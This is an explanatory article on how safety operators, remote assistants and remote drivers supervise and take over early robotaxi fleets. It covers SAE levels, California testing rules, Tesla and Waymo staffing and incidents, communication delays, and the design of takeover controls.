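# Human takeover and override in early robotaxi fleets, and training on intervention data

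## What a takeover is and who can make one

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers while driven by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving within set conditions. At first, companies usually have a person supervise the car for months or years, either from inside it or remotely, ready to act if it drives badly. When that person starts steering, braking or accelerating in place of the system, engineers call it a takeover. A takeover is one kind of intervention, which is any human action that changes or stops what the system is doing. Pressing a stop button and sending the car an instruction remotely are also interventions.

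People still help robotaxis that have no one in the driver's seat. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 cars, provided more than 400,000 rides a week, and had about 70 remote staff on duty at any moment to help cars that got stuck. That is about one person for every 43 cars, though some of the cars will have been parked or charging.

### How the car drives, and where a person's command enters

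The system repeatedly senses what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and acts on it. Most robotaxis sense with some mix of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo's lidar captures the shapes of things, its cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and its radar tracks speed through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's cars also use a detailed stored map. From the map and sensor data, the software estimates, for example, whether a cyclist will keep going straight. It then picks a path that leaves room and turns that path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. In Waymo's system, a separate check between planning and acting tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it.

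Developers once wrote a separate program for each small job, such as spotting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, but now rely on a few large neural networks. An end-to-end driving model takes this trend furthest, with a single network that engineers train to turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands. Waymo objects that it is hard to tell how a pure end-to-end model reached its decision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise that trains the whole chain together but keeps some readable intermediate results, such as a list of objects and a layout of the lanes. This design differs less from competitors' designs than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* puts it close to what Tesla and the British company Wayve describe. The intermediate results give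 anyone who studies interventions afterwards a chance of telling whether the system failed to detect a cyclist or detected the cyclist and planned badly.

A person at the wheel intervenes at the last step of this chain, using the steering wheel and pedals to override the system's commands, whatever went wrong earlier. A remote assistant intervenes earlier, at the planning step. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies most of this vocabulary, gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. The system still does all the steering and braking. Waymo (2024) compares this to phoning a friend and says its system keeps using its own sensors while it waits for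 an answer and after one arrives. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the system can also refuse the guidance and stay where it is. A stop command also applies at the planning step. It replaces the goal of finishing the trip with the goal of stopping, and usually leaves the system to carry out the stop.

### Who must respond when the system fails

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 4 matter most for robotaxis, and they differ in who must respond when the system fails. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human driver must watch the road and correct mistakes. The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the car need not warn the driver first. At Level 4, the system must respond without anyone stepping in, including when a part breaks or the car reaches the edge of the conditions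 it can handle.

Those conditions are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the developer designed the system. A domain might be the streets of one city centre, in daylight, below 25 miles an hour. Conditions can change during a trip, as when fog comes down or snow covers the lane markings, so the system itself has to judge whether a change is passing or has taken the car outside its domain.

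At that point, a Level 4 system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop for when the trip cannot or should not go on. The stop may be on the shoulder, at a depot or, if nothing better is possible, in the car's current lane. A car stopped in a live lane is less likely to crash than one driving with a failed sensor, but it can still block a fire engine. More rarely, the driving system itself loses power or computing, and a simpler function of the vehicle has to stop the car. SAE International does not count that as reaching a minimal risk condition.

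A Level 2 car and a Level 4 test car look the same from outside, because each has a person watching from the driver's seat. SAE International classifies a system by the level its maker intends, so one designed for Level 4 is Level 4 during testing too, even while a test driver supervises it and steps in. Koopman objects that this makes the distinction depend on the manufacturer's intent. Many state laws cover only Levels 3 to 5, so a company can avoid them by calling its robotaxi Level 2 and keeping a human in some role. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole.

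California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in 2026, covers a car if its maker designed it with the goal of reaching Levels 3 to 5, and officials may judge that from demonstrations or even press reports. The underlying definitions may change, since ISO lists its counterpart to the SAE document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision. In a test programme, "Level 4" describes what the system should eventually do alone, and until testing has shown that it can, the person in the car has to be as ready as a Level 2 driver.

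### One ride, four terms

In a hypothetical trip, a robotaxi takes a passenger home with a trained operator behind the wheel. The car stops at roadworks, and a remote assistant sends it a path around the cones. Later, it begins to pull out towards a cyclist. The operator brakes hard, steers back into the lane, and then switches automated mode on again. Near the end of the trip, the passenger feels sick and presses the stop button, and the car pulls in at the kerb. The passenger recovers and the ride continues. On the last street, a computer module fails, and the system parks the car and switches itself off before anyone touches the controls.

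A disengagement is the end of automated mode, whether a person or the system caused it. An override is a control whose command takes precedence over the driving system's commands.

| Event | Intervention | Takeover | Disengagement | Override used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends a path around the cones | Yes | No | No | No |
| Operator brakes for the cyclist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brake pedal |
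| Passenger presses the stop button | Yes | No | No | Stop button |
| System parks after the fault and switches off | No | No | Yes | No |

So for this ride, a company that counts takeovers would report one event, a company that counts disengagements would report two, and a company that counts interventions would report three. The assistant's path is not an override because the system could have rejected it. A pedal or button is not automatically an override either. SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay giving up control, for instance in a tight bend, so the designer has to decide whether a control takes precedence over the system and build it that way.

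Takeover time runs from the moment a person needs to act, or receives a request to act, until they use the controls.

### The people who can step in

Five kinds of people can intervene, and their powers differ a good deal.

- A safety operator has the job of watching one robotaxi continuously and stepping in when needed; California wants this person in the driver's seat, while Tesla's Austin service opened with the operator on the passenger side.
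- A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal from elsewhere, and does not steer or brake it.
- A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time from elsewhere, as Changing Lanes reports of the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide.
- A passenger has no part in the driving but may be able to demand a stop.
- An emergency crew, such as police or firefighters, may need to immobilise the car, move it, or order a whole fleet out of an area.

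The line between remote assistant and remote driver is disputed. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever companies call them, and that we should judge whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together. That goes too far under the SAE definitions, because someone who approves a path is not working the brakes. But California's rules partly support Koopman, since they require every remote assistant to be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and hold it there, which goes well beyond giving advice. The Office of Senator Markey (2026), which questioned seven American operators about their remote staff, makes a distinction that is more useful to designers. It argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup on board.

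### The stages of a launch

A launch usually goes through four stages. The company tests with a safety operator and no public passengers, then offers public rides with the operator still there, then tests without an operator, and finally opens a driverless service to the public. The details vary by place, but California's stages are a convenient example because the state has written them down.

Before a company puts any of its cars on a public road in California, it must test them under controlled conditions that resemble the intended domain as closely as practicable. It then needs a permit to test with a driver. Members of the public may ride along during testing, but the company cannot charge them or earn anything from the ride. To apply for driverless testing, it must first log 50,000 miles in automated mode with a test driver, across the whole operational design domain. California DMV's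 *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* calls the last stage deployment, meaning operation outside a testing programme. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a requirement of 50,000 miles at each phase of testing and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

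At the four million miles a week that Waymo reports, its fleet covers fifty thousand miles in about two hours. The mileage is a low entry requirement, and the safety case has to provide most of the evidence that the vehicles are safe.

The stages also overlap, and a company can return to an earlier one. A company that wants to take its driverless test cars into a new district or onto faster roads must first complete another 25,000 miles with a driver. It must also keep its permit for testing with a driver while it tests without one. If something goes wrong, the department can order a human back into the car. A mature company may therefore have safety operators in its cars in one city but not in another.

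### Two purposes that can conflict

An intervention prevents immediate harm and provides evidence for improving later versions of the system. In the imagined ride, the braking that saved the cyclist also marked a place where the software planned badly. Engineers can search for similar cases, change the software and test the change. They can also train the software to copy the operator's response, an approach called imitation learning.

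Preventing a crash and learning what the system would have done call for different timing. An operator who cares only about protecting a cyclist will brake at the first doubt. The company then has a record of a human braking but doesn't know whether the system was about to brake too. Waiting to find out would produce much better evidence, but the operator may hit somebody. There is also little time to wait. Koopman puts human response time at a fraction of a second in the best case, and at tens of seconds when the situation is complicated enough to need thought.

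The right action for an operator can still be a poor example for a car to learn from. A hard swerve may prevent a collision, but no one would want a car to learn it as ordinary driving.

Other problems leave no trace. Waymo argues that driving without a human on board reveals novel situations that people might otherwise "unconsciously smooth over". For example, an operator who slows a little early at an awkward junction every day may prevent anyone from seeing what the car would do there. Waymo goes further and claims that no amount of driving with a test driver can reproduce what its system meets when it is fully in charge. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since it has driverless miles and most of its rivals don't. Still, the narrower point seems right, because a record of supervised driving reflects both the system and the supervisor.

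Both purposes become harder to serve as the software improves. Interventions become rarer, so each month of testing yields less evidence from them, and the operator gets worse at the job. Koopman imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, and doubts that any supervisor would be ready to brake at the thousandth.

On a public road, safety has to come before learning what the car would have done. California requires a test driver who can take over immediately, with no exception for letting the car continue in order to gather evidence. Engineers can try to recover some of the lost evidence later with a counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if the person had not intervened. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions change what it sees next, because the traffic in a plain recording cannot react when the simulated car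 behaves differently. The result is still an estimate, and when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, California requires the company to report it even if the simulation predicts that nothing would have happened.

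## Choosing where the human supervisor works

Robotaxi companies have put the person who supervises the car in the driver's seat, in the front passenger seat, in a second car driving behind, or at a desk in an office. The location largely determines which mistakes that person can correct. Someone at the wheel can react to a mistake that the driving system has not detected. A remote assistant usually learns of a problem only when the system detects it and sends a request for help. That works well for a blocked street, but not for a cyclist the software has failed to detect. Remote supervision costs far less per car, though, and a company has to adopt it eventually to make money from robotaxis.

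| Position | What the person can see | Commands available | What delays them | People on duty per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | The road, all the mirrors and the car's display | Steering, brake, accelerator, stop commands | Noticing the problem and reacting | One |
| Front passenger seat | Almost the same road, without the driver's mirrors | Stop commands, but no pedals | Noticing and reacting, then waiting for the system to carry out the stop | One |
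| Following car | The robotaxi from behind, and little of what lies ahead of it | A stop command, if the company has fitted a radio link | The radio link, or a walk to the stopped car | At least one, plus a second car |
| Remote desk, advising | Camera views and the system's own picture of the scene | Answers, a new path or goal, a stop | Waiting for a free assistant, the network, understanding the scene | About one for 43 cars at Waymo |
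| Remote desk, driving | Camera views | Steering, brake and accelerator, often at low speed only | The network, on every correction | One while driving, shared between cars otherwise |

Each "one" in the last column requires more than one full-time worker. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla's service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day in early September. Keeping an operator in one car for those hours would have taken 112 hours of work a week, or 2.8 workers on a 40-hour week, not counting cover for breaks and holidays. A round-the-clock service needs 4.2 workers per position. At that rate, putting an operator in each of Waymo's 3,000 cars would take about 12,600 people, while staffing 70 remote desks would take about 300.

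### The driver's seat and California's rule

An operator in the driver's seat has the view and controls that the car's designers intended for a driver. They can steer round an obstacle or accelerate out of a junction as well as brake, and they don't need a network connection.

California requires the supervisor to sit in the driver's seat during supervised testing. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the rules the state adopted in April 2026, defines a test driver as someone physically in the driver's seat who monitors the road, supervises the system and can take over immediately. A company needs a driverless testing permit to run a test car on public roads without such a person. An operator in the passenger seat does not qualify, even with a stop button, so California has no intermediate stage between a person with full controls and a car that the company is prepared to run with the driver's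 seat empty.

According to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), Nuro, which develops driving systems, and its partner Uber announced on 24 November that they had taken the safety operator out of their test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Employees will ride first, and the companies expect to admit the public in the first quarter of 2027.

The drawback of putting the supervisor in the driver's seat is that the car's record reflects the operator as well as the system. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes an almost flawless Tesla ride in San Francisco but discounts it, partly because a person sat at the wheel ready to step in. The first company to move its operators to the front passenger seat partly addressed this problem.

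### Tesla in Austin, from the passenger seat to an empty car

Tesla opened its robotaxi service to the public in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, in an area of roughly 20 square miles. Each car had a safety operator, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat.

There is a reasonable case for putting the operator in a seat without pedals. The operator can't make small, early corrections, so the system has to do all the driving, and the miles between stops are better evidence of what it can do alone. The operator's commands also resemble the ones a remote assistant will have later. The company can find out how often stopping the car is enough while somebody is still in it.

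On slow streets, a stop button is often enough for the supervisor. In one early incident, a UPS truck reversed towards a robotaxi, and the operator pressed "Stop in Lane" on the car's screen. The car stopped without a collision, and access to the steering wheel and pedals would have added little.

However, an operator in that seat can do little well except stop the car. If the car has halted across a junction with a lorry approaching, the safe move is to drive on, but the operator can't reach the accelerator. They can reach across for the steering wheel, but this is slow and clumsy. In another incident, the operator had to change seats in the road before driving the car by hand, which left it standing in traffic for about a minute with nobody in a position to drive it.

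The empty driver's seat also made good publicity. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reports that the early riders were mainly influencers, who were likely to film the empty seat, and a handful of selected customers. The publicity value is a reason to ask for more than the engineering argument before accepting the arrangement, though it doesn't refute that argument.

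From September 2025, Tesla put the operator behind the wheel for trips that used highways and left operators in the passenger seat on other trips. In doing so, Tesla in effect conceded the critics' main point for fast roads. A stop in the lane may be merely awkward at 25 miles an hour, but at 65 it can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. The change doesn't prove that the passenger seat was unsafe on city streets, where the public evidence is mostly a few riders' videos. Still, the passenger seat saves no wages, because each car needs one operator either way. It produces cleaner evidence about the system but leaves the operator unable to steer or accelerate. For a system with a short record, California's rule of keeping the operator behind the wheel looks like the better default.

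In December 2025, Tesla began testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. On 22 January 2026, it began offering rides without an operator. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) quotes the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying this applied to "a few" of the cars. The rest kept their operators.

Observers soon noticed a second Tesla following the empty robotaxis. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* cites a report that drivers followed the robotaxis for the entire trip, presumably as a precaution. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* says nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose. A man who filmed a ride guessed that Tesla was using the second car for validation.

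Whatever Tesla's purpose, a following car is the most expensive of the four positions, since every robotaxi needs a second vehicle and at least one more person. That person is also poorly placed to prevent a crash. They can see the robotaxi's brake lights and the traffic alongside, but the robotaxi blocks much of their view ahead. Without a radio stop command, they cannot stop it from making a bad turn. They can, however, reach a stranded car within a minute, help the passenger and move the car out of the way. That may be worth the expense for a few cars over a few weeks, while a company learns how its cars perform without a supervisor inside.

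The service without operators grew unevenly. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) counted 27 cars without operators in Austin in mid-May and only 20 in early June, just as Tesla was widening the area they served. By August the operators seemed to be gone. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* describes 170 rides over two weeks, in 54 cars, none with an operator on board. The figures come from Robotaxi Tracker, which relies mostly on riders logging their own trips, so they cover what people happened to record. The project's creator had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. But riders' posts elsewhere matched the count, and Teslarati reports that by early September Tesla had removed operators from most of its service outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

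Tesla has kept enlarging the Austin service since then. Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) reports that the service covered 690 square miles after an expansion on 2 December 2026, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, indicated soon afterwards that highway trips were coming.

Where the operator works depends on local rules as well as on the software. In the Bay Area, a person still sits at the wheel of every Tesla robotaxi. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) explains that the state therefore treats the service like a limousine company. The Next Web points out that Texas has no permit regime like Nevada's, where Tesla asked to run 5,000 cars and got permission for 10.

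With its newer robotaxi, the two-seat Cybercab, Tesla is also giving up the option of putting an operator back at the wheel. If a software update turns out badly, Tesla can do that in its older Model Y cars, but the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 773 Cybercabs among the 1,507 vehicles that Tesla had registered for driverless operation in Texas by mid-November, although not every registered car is carrying passengers.

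A bystander who sees an empty seat in a robotaxi can't tell whether someone is watching from an office. In August 2026 a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi that crept up to a row of plastic posts, reversed, crept forward again and then drove through them. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the system decided this alone or a remote worker approved it.

### From a car's request to its next move

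Waymo has published more than its rivals about how remote assistance works. Its assistants respond to requests from cars rather than watching a set of cars continuously. A car might send a request when a delivery van is blocking a narrow street and the only way round it crosses the centre line.

1. The driving system finds that it cannot settle what to do. It slows or stops, keeps its sensors running, and sends a request for help.
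2. Software passes the request to an assistant who has the right qualifications for it.
3. Camera views reach the assistant's desk. Waymo gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centre abroad.
4. The assistant works out that the van is parked and unloading, and sends an answer or suggests a path around it.
5. The driving system compares the suggestion with what its sensors show by then, and accepts or rejects it.
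6. If the system accepts, it plans the exact path and does the steering and braking itself.

Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* (Swedish for "Nobody wants to tell how often robotaxis get help") reports that some requests are about whether the cabin is clean, and others are about whether the car may pass an emergency vehicle. A typical exchange lasts a few seconds, and in the great majority of cases the car has solved the problem before the assistant answers. Counting requests would therefore exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. Counting the answers that changed what the car did would be more useful.

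The network delay hardly matters when the car is standing still. A question to the overseas centre and its answer spend half a second in total on the network, assuming equal delays in both directions, and a person needs longer than that just to take in the picture. The delay matters more when the car is moving or the scene is changing, because the assistant may be answering from an outdated picture of the street.

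The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) collected delay figures from other companies. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds one way. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to desk and 80 back, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Tesla and the lorry developer Aurora gave no figures. The report treats this spread as a serious risk but acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote advice dangerous. California requires each company to state its average and maximum delay and explain how it tested that its operations can cope with them, which seems sensible while nobody knows where a limit should be.

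Wrong answers from remote assistants are a more serious worry than slow ones. All seven companies assured the Senator's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The report contrasts this with an incident examined by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. A Waymo car asked a remote assistant about a school bus, relied on the incorrect information it received, and passed the bus while its stop sign was extended. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does reveal a weakness in the companies' assurance. A car asks for help when its own sensors haven't settled a question, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A company could require a second assistant to agree before a car acts on the few answers that might get someone killed, such as permission to pass a school bus when a child could be crossing in front of it.

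### Driving the car from a desk

Remote driving removes that check, because the person's commands go to the steering and brakes. Tesla allows it as a last resort, after a passenger or the driving system has requested help and remote staff have tried everything short of driving. A remote worker may then take control if the car is moving at no more than about 2 miles an hour. Independent en Español's *Tesla reconoció que, en “raras ocasiones”, sus robotaxis pueden ser manejados* reports this limit and adds that the worker can drive at up to 10 miles an hour once the driving system has granted access. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for an employee or an emergency crew to fetch it.

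That helps when a robotaxi is blocking a lane. But the remote driver sees the road through cameras, after a delay, and each correction takes more time to reach the car. The Senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay as short as 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time, which is enough for it to hit a kerb it would otherwise have narrowly missed.

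Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that Tesla reported in Austin, both with a remote driver in control. In July 2025 an operator in a robotaxi asked for help, and a remote driver took over, sped up, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 a remote driver hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles an hour. Neither car had passengers. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, covers four more crash reports from Tesla that July, one of which is classified as a remote operator collision.

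In both crashes that Engadget describes, a safety operator sat behind the wheel while a remote operator with a worse view drove, although either could have steered or braked. A company that allows remote driving with someone on board has to decide in advance which of them has control, and the person in the car should be able to end the remote session by braking. The speed limit kept the crashes minor but did not prevent them. Since Tesla does not say how often its staff drive remotely, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from the two or three collisions.

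Waymo says that it does not use remote driving. It told the Senate in February 2026 that some of its American staff could, in rare circumstances, prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company said that this had never happened outside training. Elektroniktidningen still counts the function as remote driving. Under California's definition, which is based on real-time control, a staff member would probably be driving if they had to hold down a button to keep the car rolling, but probably not if they sent one instruction and the car controlled the movement itself.

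### When the connection fails

The danger of losing the connection depends on what the car is doing. A car that is driving normally and needs no help can often keep going for a while. A car that is waiting for an answer is already stopped or slow, and the danger is that it will keep blocking traffic. Losing the connection is most dangerous during remote driving, because the person's commands stop. The car then has to detect the loss and brake on its own, since the last command it received might have been to accelerate.

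Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars will seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, when they cannot reach a remote assistant in time. The office reads this as a concession that the cars rely on remote help, which is partly fair. The companies need the connection to keep the service running, but a car that pulls over safely without it doesn't need it to stay safe. The report's better objection is that the car may need help to pull over, for instance in a street with no free kerb.

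The California DMV requires companies that test without a driver to use a redundant communications network and to monitor the link continuously. They must also describe what the car can do when the link weakens or fails, and who is responsible for dealing with a car that has stopped. A backup network helps less if it can fail at the same time as the first. Two mobile networks can share a mast or a power supply, and a power cut that turns off the traffic lights may also disable both networks.

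### Staffing for the day when every car asks at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested Waymo's remote assistants by knocking out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the driving system sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going ahead. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for a response, adding to the congestion.

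Here is an example of how this happens. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 assistants on duty, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour. That makes 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about eight assistants busy, so 20 seems more than enough. During a blackout, however, each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The 20 assistants can give a total of 40 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 25 minutes on average. In that time, it drives for five minutes, waits in the queue for more than 19 minutes, quite possibly at a junction, and is served for half a minute.

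Answering every request promptly would take about 90 assistants, who would have almost nothing to do for the rest of the year. It makes more sense to reduce the number of requests by having one person confirm that a district's signals are dead and send that information to the whole fleet. Waymo said it would take a similar approach by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The confirmation requests had made each car safer, but they disrupted traffic once hundreds of cars were sending them together. Waymo said it had introduced them out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

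The published staffing ratios are little guide to days like that, but they do limit how much help the cars can get on average. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in. Tesla called the information a trade secret, and the engineering professor Missy Cummings told *Wired*, as Futurism reports, that companies hide it because it would expose how limited the systems are. But 70 people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Spread over Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, that is about 106 seconds of paid time per ride. Help with driving must take up less than that, because the same staff also wait for requests, check cabins and deal with crashes. So the average Waymo ride cannot involve much remote help, although a few rides may involve a great deal.

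Tesla does not disclose how many cars one remote worker covers, so such an estimate is not possible for its fleet. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a report that Tesla has described using remote operators in Austin and the Bay Area to back up the drivers in its California cars. A ratio for that service would be hard to compare with Waymo's because the drivers deal with most of what goes wrong.

California's rules set no minimum number of remote assistants, but a company has to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many people must be available at a given time. The rules do set one response time, for calls from emergency services. Since July 2026, companies applying for driverless test permits must certify that someone who knows the car's situation will answer these calls within 30 seconds. A company that staffs for average demand could easily miss that target on the day of a power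 cut, when fire crews are also likely to call.

### Who may work at a remote desk, and where

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo disclosed that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work there and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. None of the other six companies uses remote staff overseas.

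Senator Markey's office objects that Waymo's overseas staff work too far away and need a local driving licence but not an American one. The distance objection is weaker, because an extra tenth of a second of delay makes little difference to a car that has stopped to request help. Licensing matters more, because an assistant who decides whether a car may pass a school bus has to know the American rules. But a licence is only rough evidence of that knowledge, and an examination on the kinds of request assistants handle would test it more directly.

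California's rules focus more on a remote worker's qualifications than on their location. A remote assistant needs a valid driver's licence, which need not be American, and may handle only the types of request for which the company has trained and certified them. Remote drivers face stricter conditions, closer to those for a test driver in the car. Each needs a named permit from the state, three years with a valid licence, and no at-fault injury crashes on their record. Their employer must also tell the state which driving tasks they may perform, in what circumstances, and how it will keep fatigue from affecting them. In effect, the state bases its requirements on how directly the person controls the car, which is a better guide to the risk than where they work.

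No federal standards cover this work. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings with a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Axios reports that Markey wants the agency to investigate. He is also working on a bill that would make companies disclose how often their remote staff step in.

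## Designing the controls for taking over

A safety operator at the wheel can often brake or steer within about a second, but that only helps if the car gives up control when they do. The operator notices that something is wrong, decides what to do, and presses a pedal or turns the wheel. The driving system then releases control, and the operator has to steady a car that may already be on a dangerous path.

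The driver's action and the system's release of control can overlap. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using Level 2 systems on real roads, and looked closely at 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system released control. The median overlap was only 0.08 seconds, but a badly designed control can make it much longer, so that the driver and the computer are both turning the steering wheel.

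### Noticing the problem

Sometimes the system requests a takeover by alerting the operator with a sound, a light or a vibration, for example when it detects a failed sensor or is about to leave its operational design domain. At other times the car starts doing the wrong thing without warning, which engineers call a silent failure. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on takeover experiments, gives two causes in Level 2 cars: the system fails to detect an object, or it shuts down suddenly without a request. The software may also mistake another marking for the edge of the lane and follow it.

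For requested takeovers, the main design choice is how to get the operator's attention. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies. A sound or a vibration produced takeovers about 1.4 seconds sooner than a visual signal alone, although only a few of the studies tested this. *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* describes an experiment that gave everyone both a sound and a visual warning on the centre console, and half the participants said they had not seen the visual one. A request should therefore start with a sound or a vibrating seat, and any light should be close to the operator's view of the road. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, also warn that people may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

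In a silent failure, the operator can notice the problem only by watching the road and the car's movements. A display of the objects the system has detected can help, because the operator may see that a cyclist is missing from it before the car moves. But the display takes the operator's eyes off the street, so it has to be simple enough to read at a glance.

Warnings cannot be the main protection. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, that vehicle was visible on the video but appeared in the car's recorded data late, inconsistently or not at all. They could not tell which component was responsible, but a system that hasn't registered an object is unlikely to warn anyone about it. Warnings may also encourage people to rely on them. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues,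 2026), 50 volunteers supervised a simulated car that began to follow too closely, and whether the car warned them affected their trust more than the amount of traffic did. An operator has to keep watching the road even when the alarms work well. The operator of Uber's test car was not watching the road before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Deciding to act

People wait longer to take over when a failure develops slowly. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had drivers in a simulator supervise a car on a bend. A steering error then made the car drift towards the edge of the road, with no alert. According to a line fitted to the results, drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds when the car would have left the road in 3 seconds, and after about 3.5 seconds when it would have left in 6. For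 each extra second available, they waited about 0.64 seconds longer, so their safety margin grew by only about 0.36 seconds.

When participants' only task was supervising the car, every takeover came before the car left the lane, and listening for target letters at the same time slowed them by only about 0.1 seconds. But every trial contained a steering error, so they had good reason to expect one, whereas a robotaxi operator may see nothing go wrong for days. About 61% of the variation in response times came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, compared with 35% from differences between people. This matters for design because even a good operator will sometimes be slow.

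A company can make it easier for operators to decide when to take over by giving them fixed triggers. For example, it could tell them to take over whenever a wheel touches the lane line, or when the car has not begun to slow by a certain distance from an occupied crossing. Operators then don't have to guess whether the system is about to recover. Fixed triggers also cause some unnecessary takeovers, and no list of them will cover everything that happens on a street.

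### Steering and pedal thresholds

The car needs to distinguish deliberate inputs from accidental ones. For steering, a common method is to measure the torque (twisting force) the person applies to the wheel and give them control when it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the takeover threshold is 3 newton metres of steering torque and the wheel has a radius of 19 centimetres. A push of about 16 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a 1.6-kilogram bag, is then enough. An operator could reach that by resting an arm on the wheel or gripping it over a pothole. At a threshold of 10 newton metres, the operator would need to pull with about 53 newtons, possibly against the system's motor. When the motor disengages, the force the operator is still applying can swing the car too far.

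The designer can also require the torque to last for a short time, which filters out bumps. During a wait of 0.2 seconds, the car travels about 2 metres at 40 km/h and nearly 6 metres at 105 km/h.

An accidental disengagement is most dangerous when the driver doesn't notice it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and classified 111 of them as inadvertent steering override. In these crashes, the automatic steering was off but cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. On a bend with a radius of 80 metres, a car at 40 km/h whose wheels straighten will be about 0.8 metres off its path within a second, enough to put a typical car at the edge of its lane. Tesla's recall remedy for its driver-assistance software, which Teslarati quotes, included simpler ways to engage and disengage the steering function.

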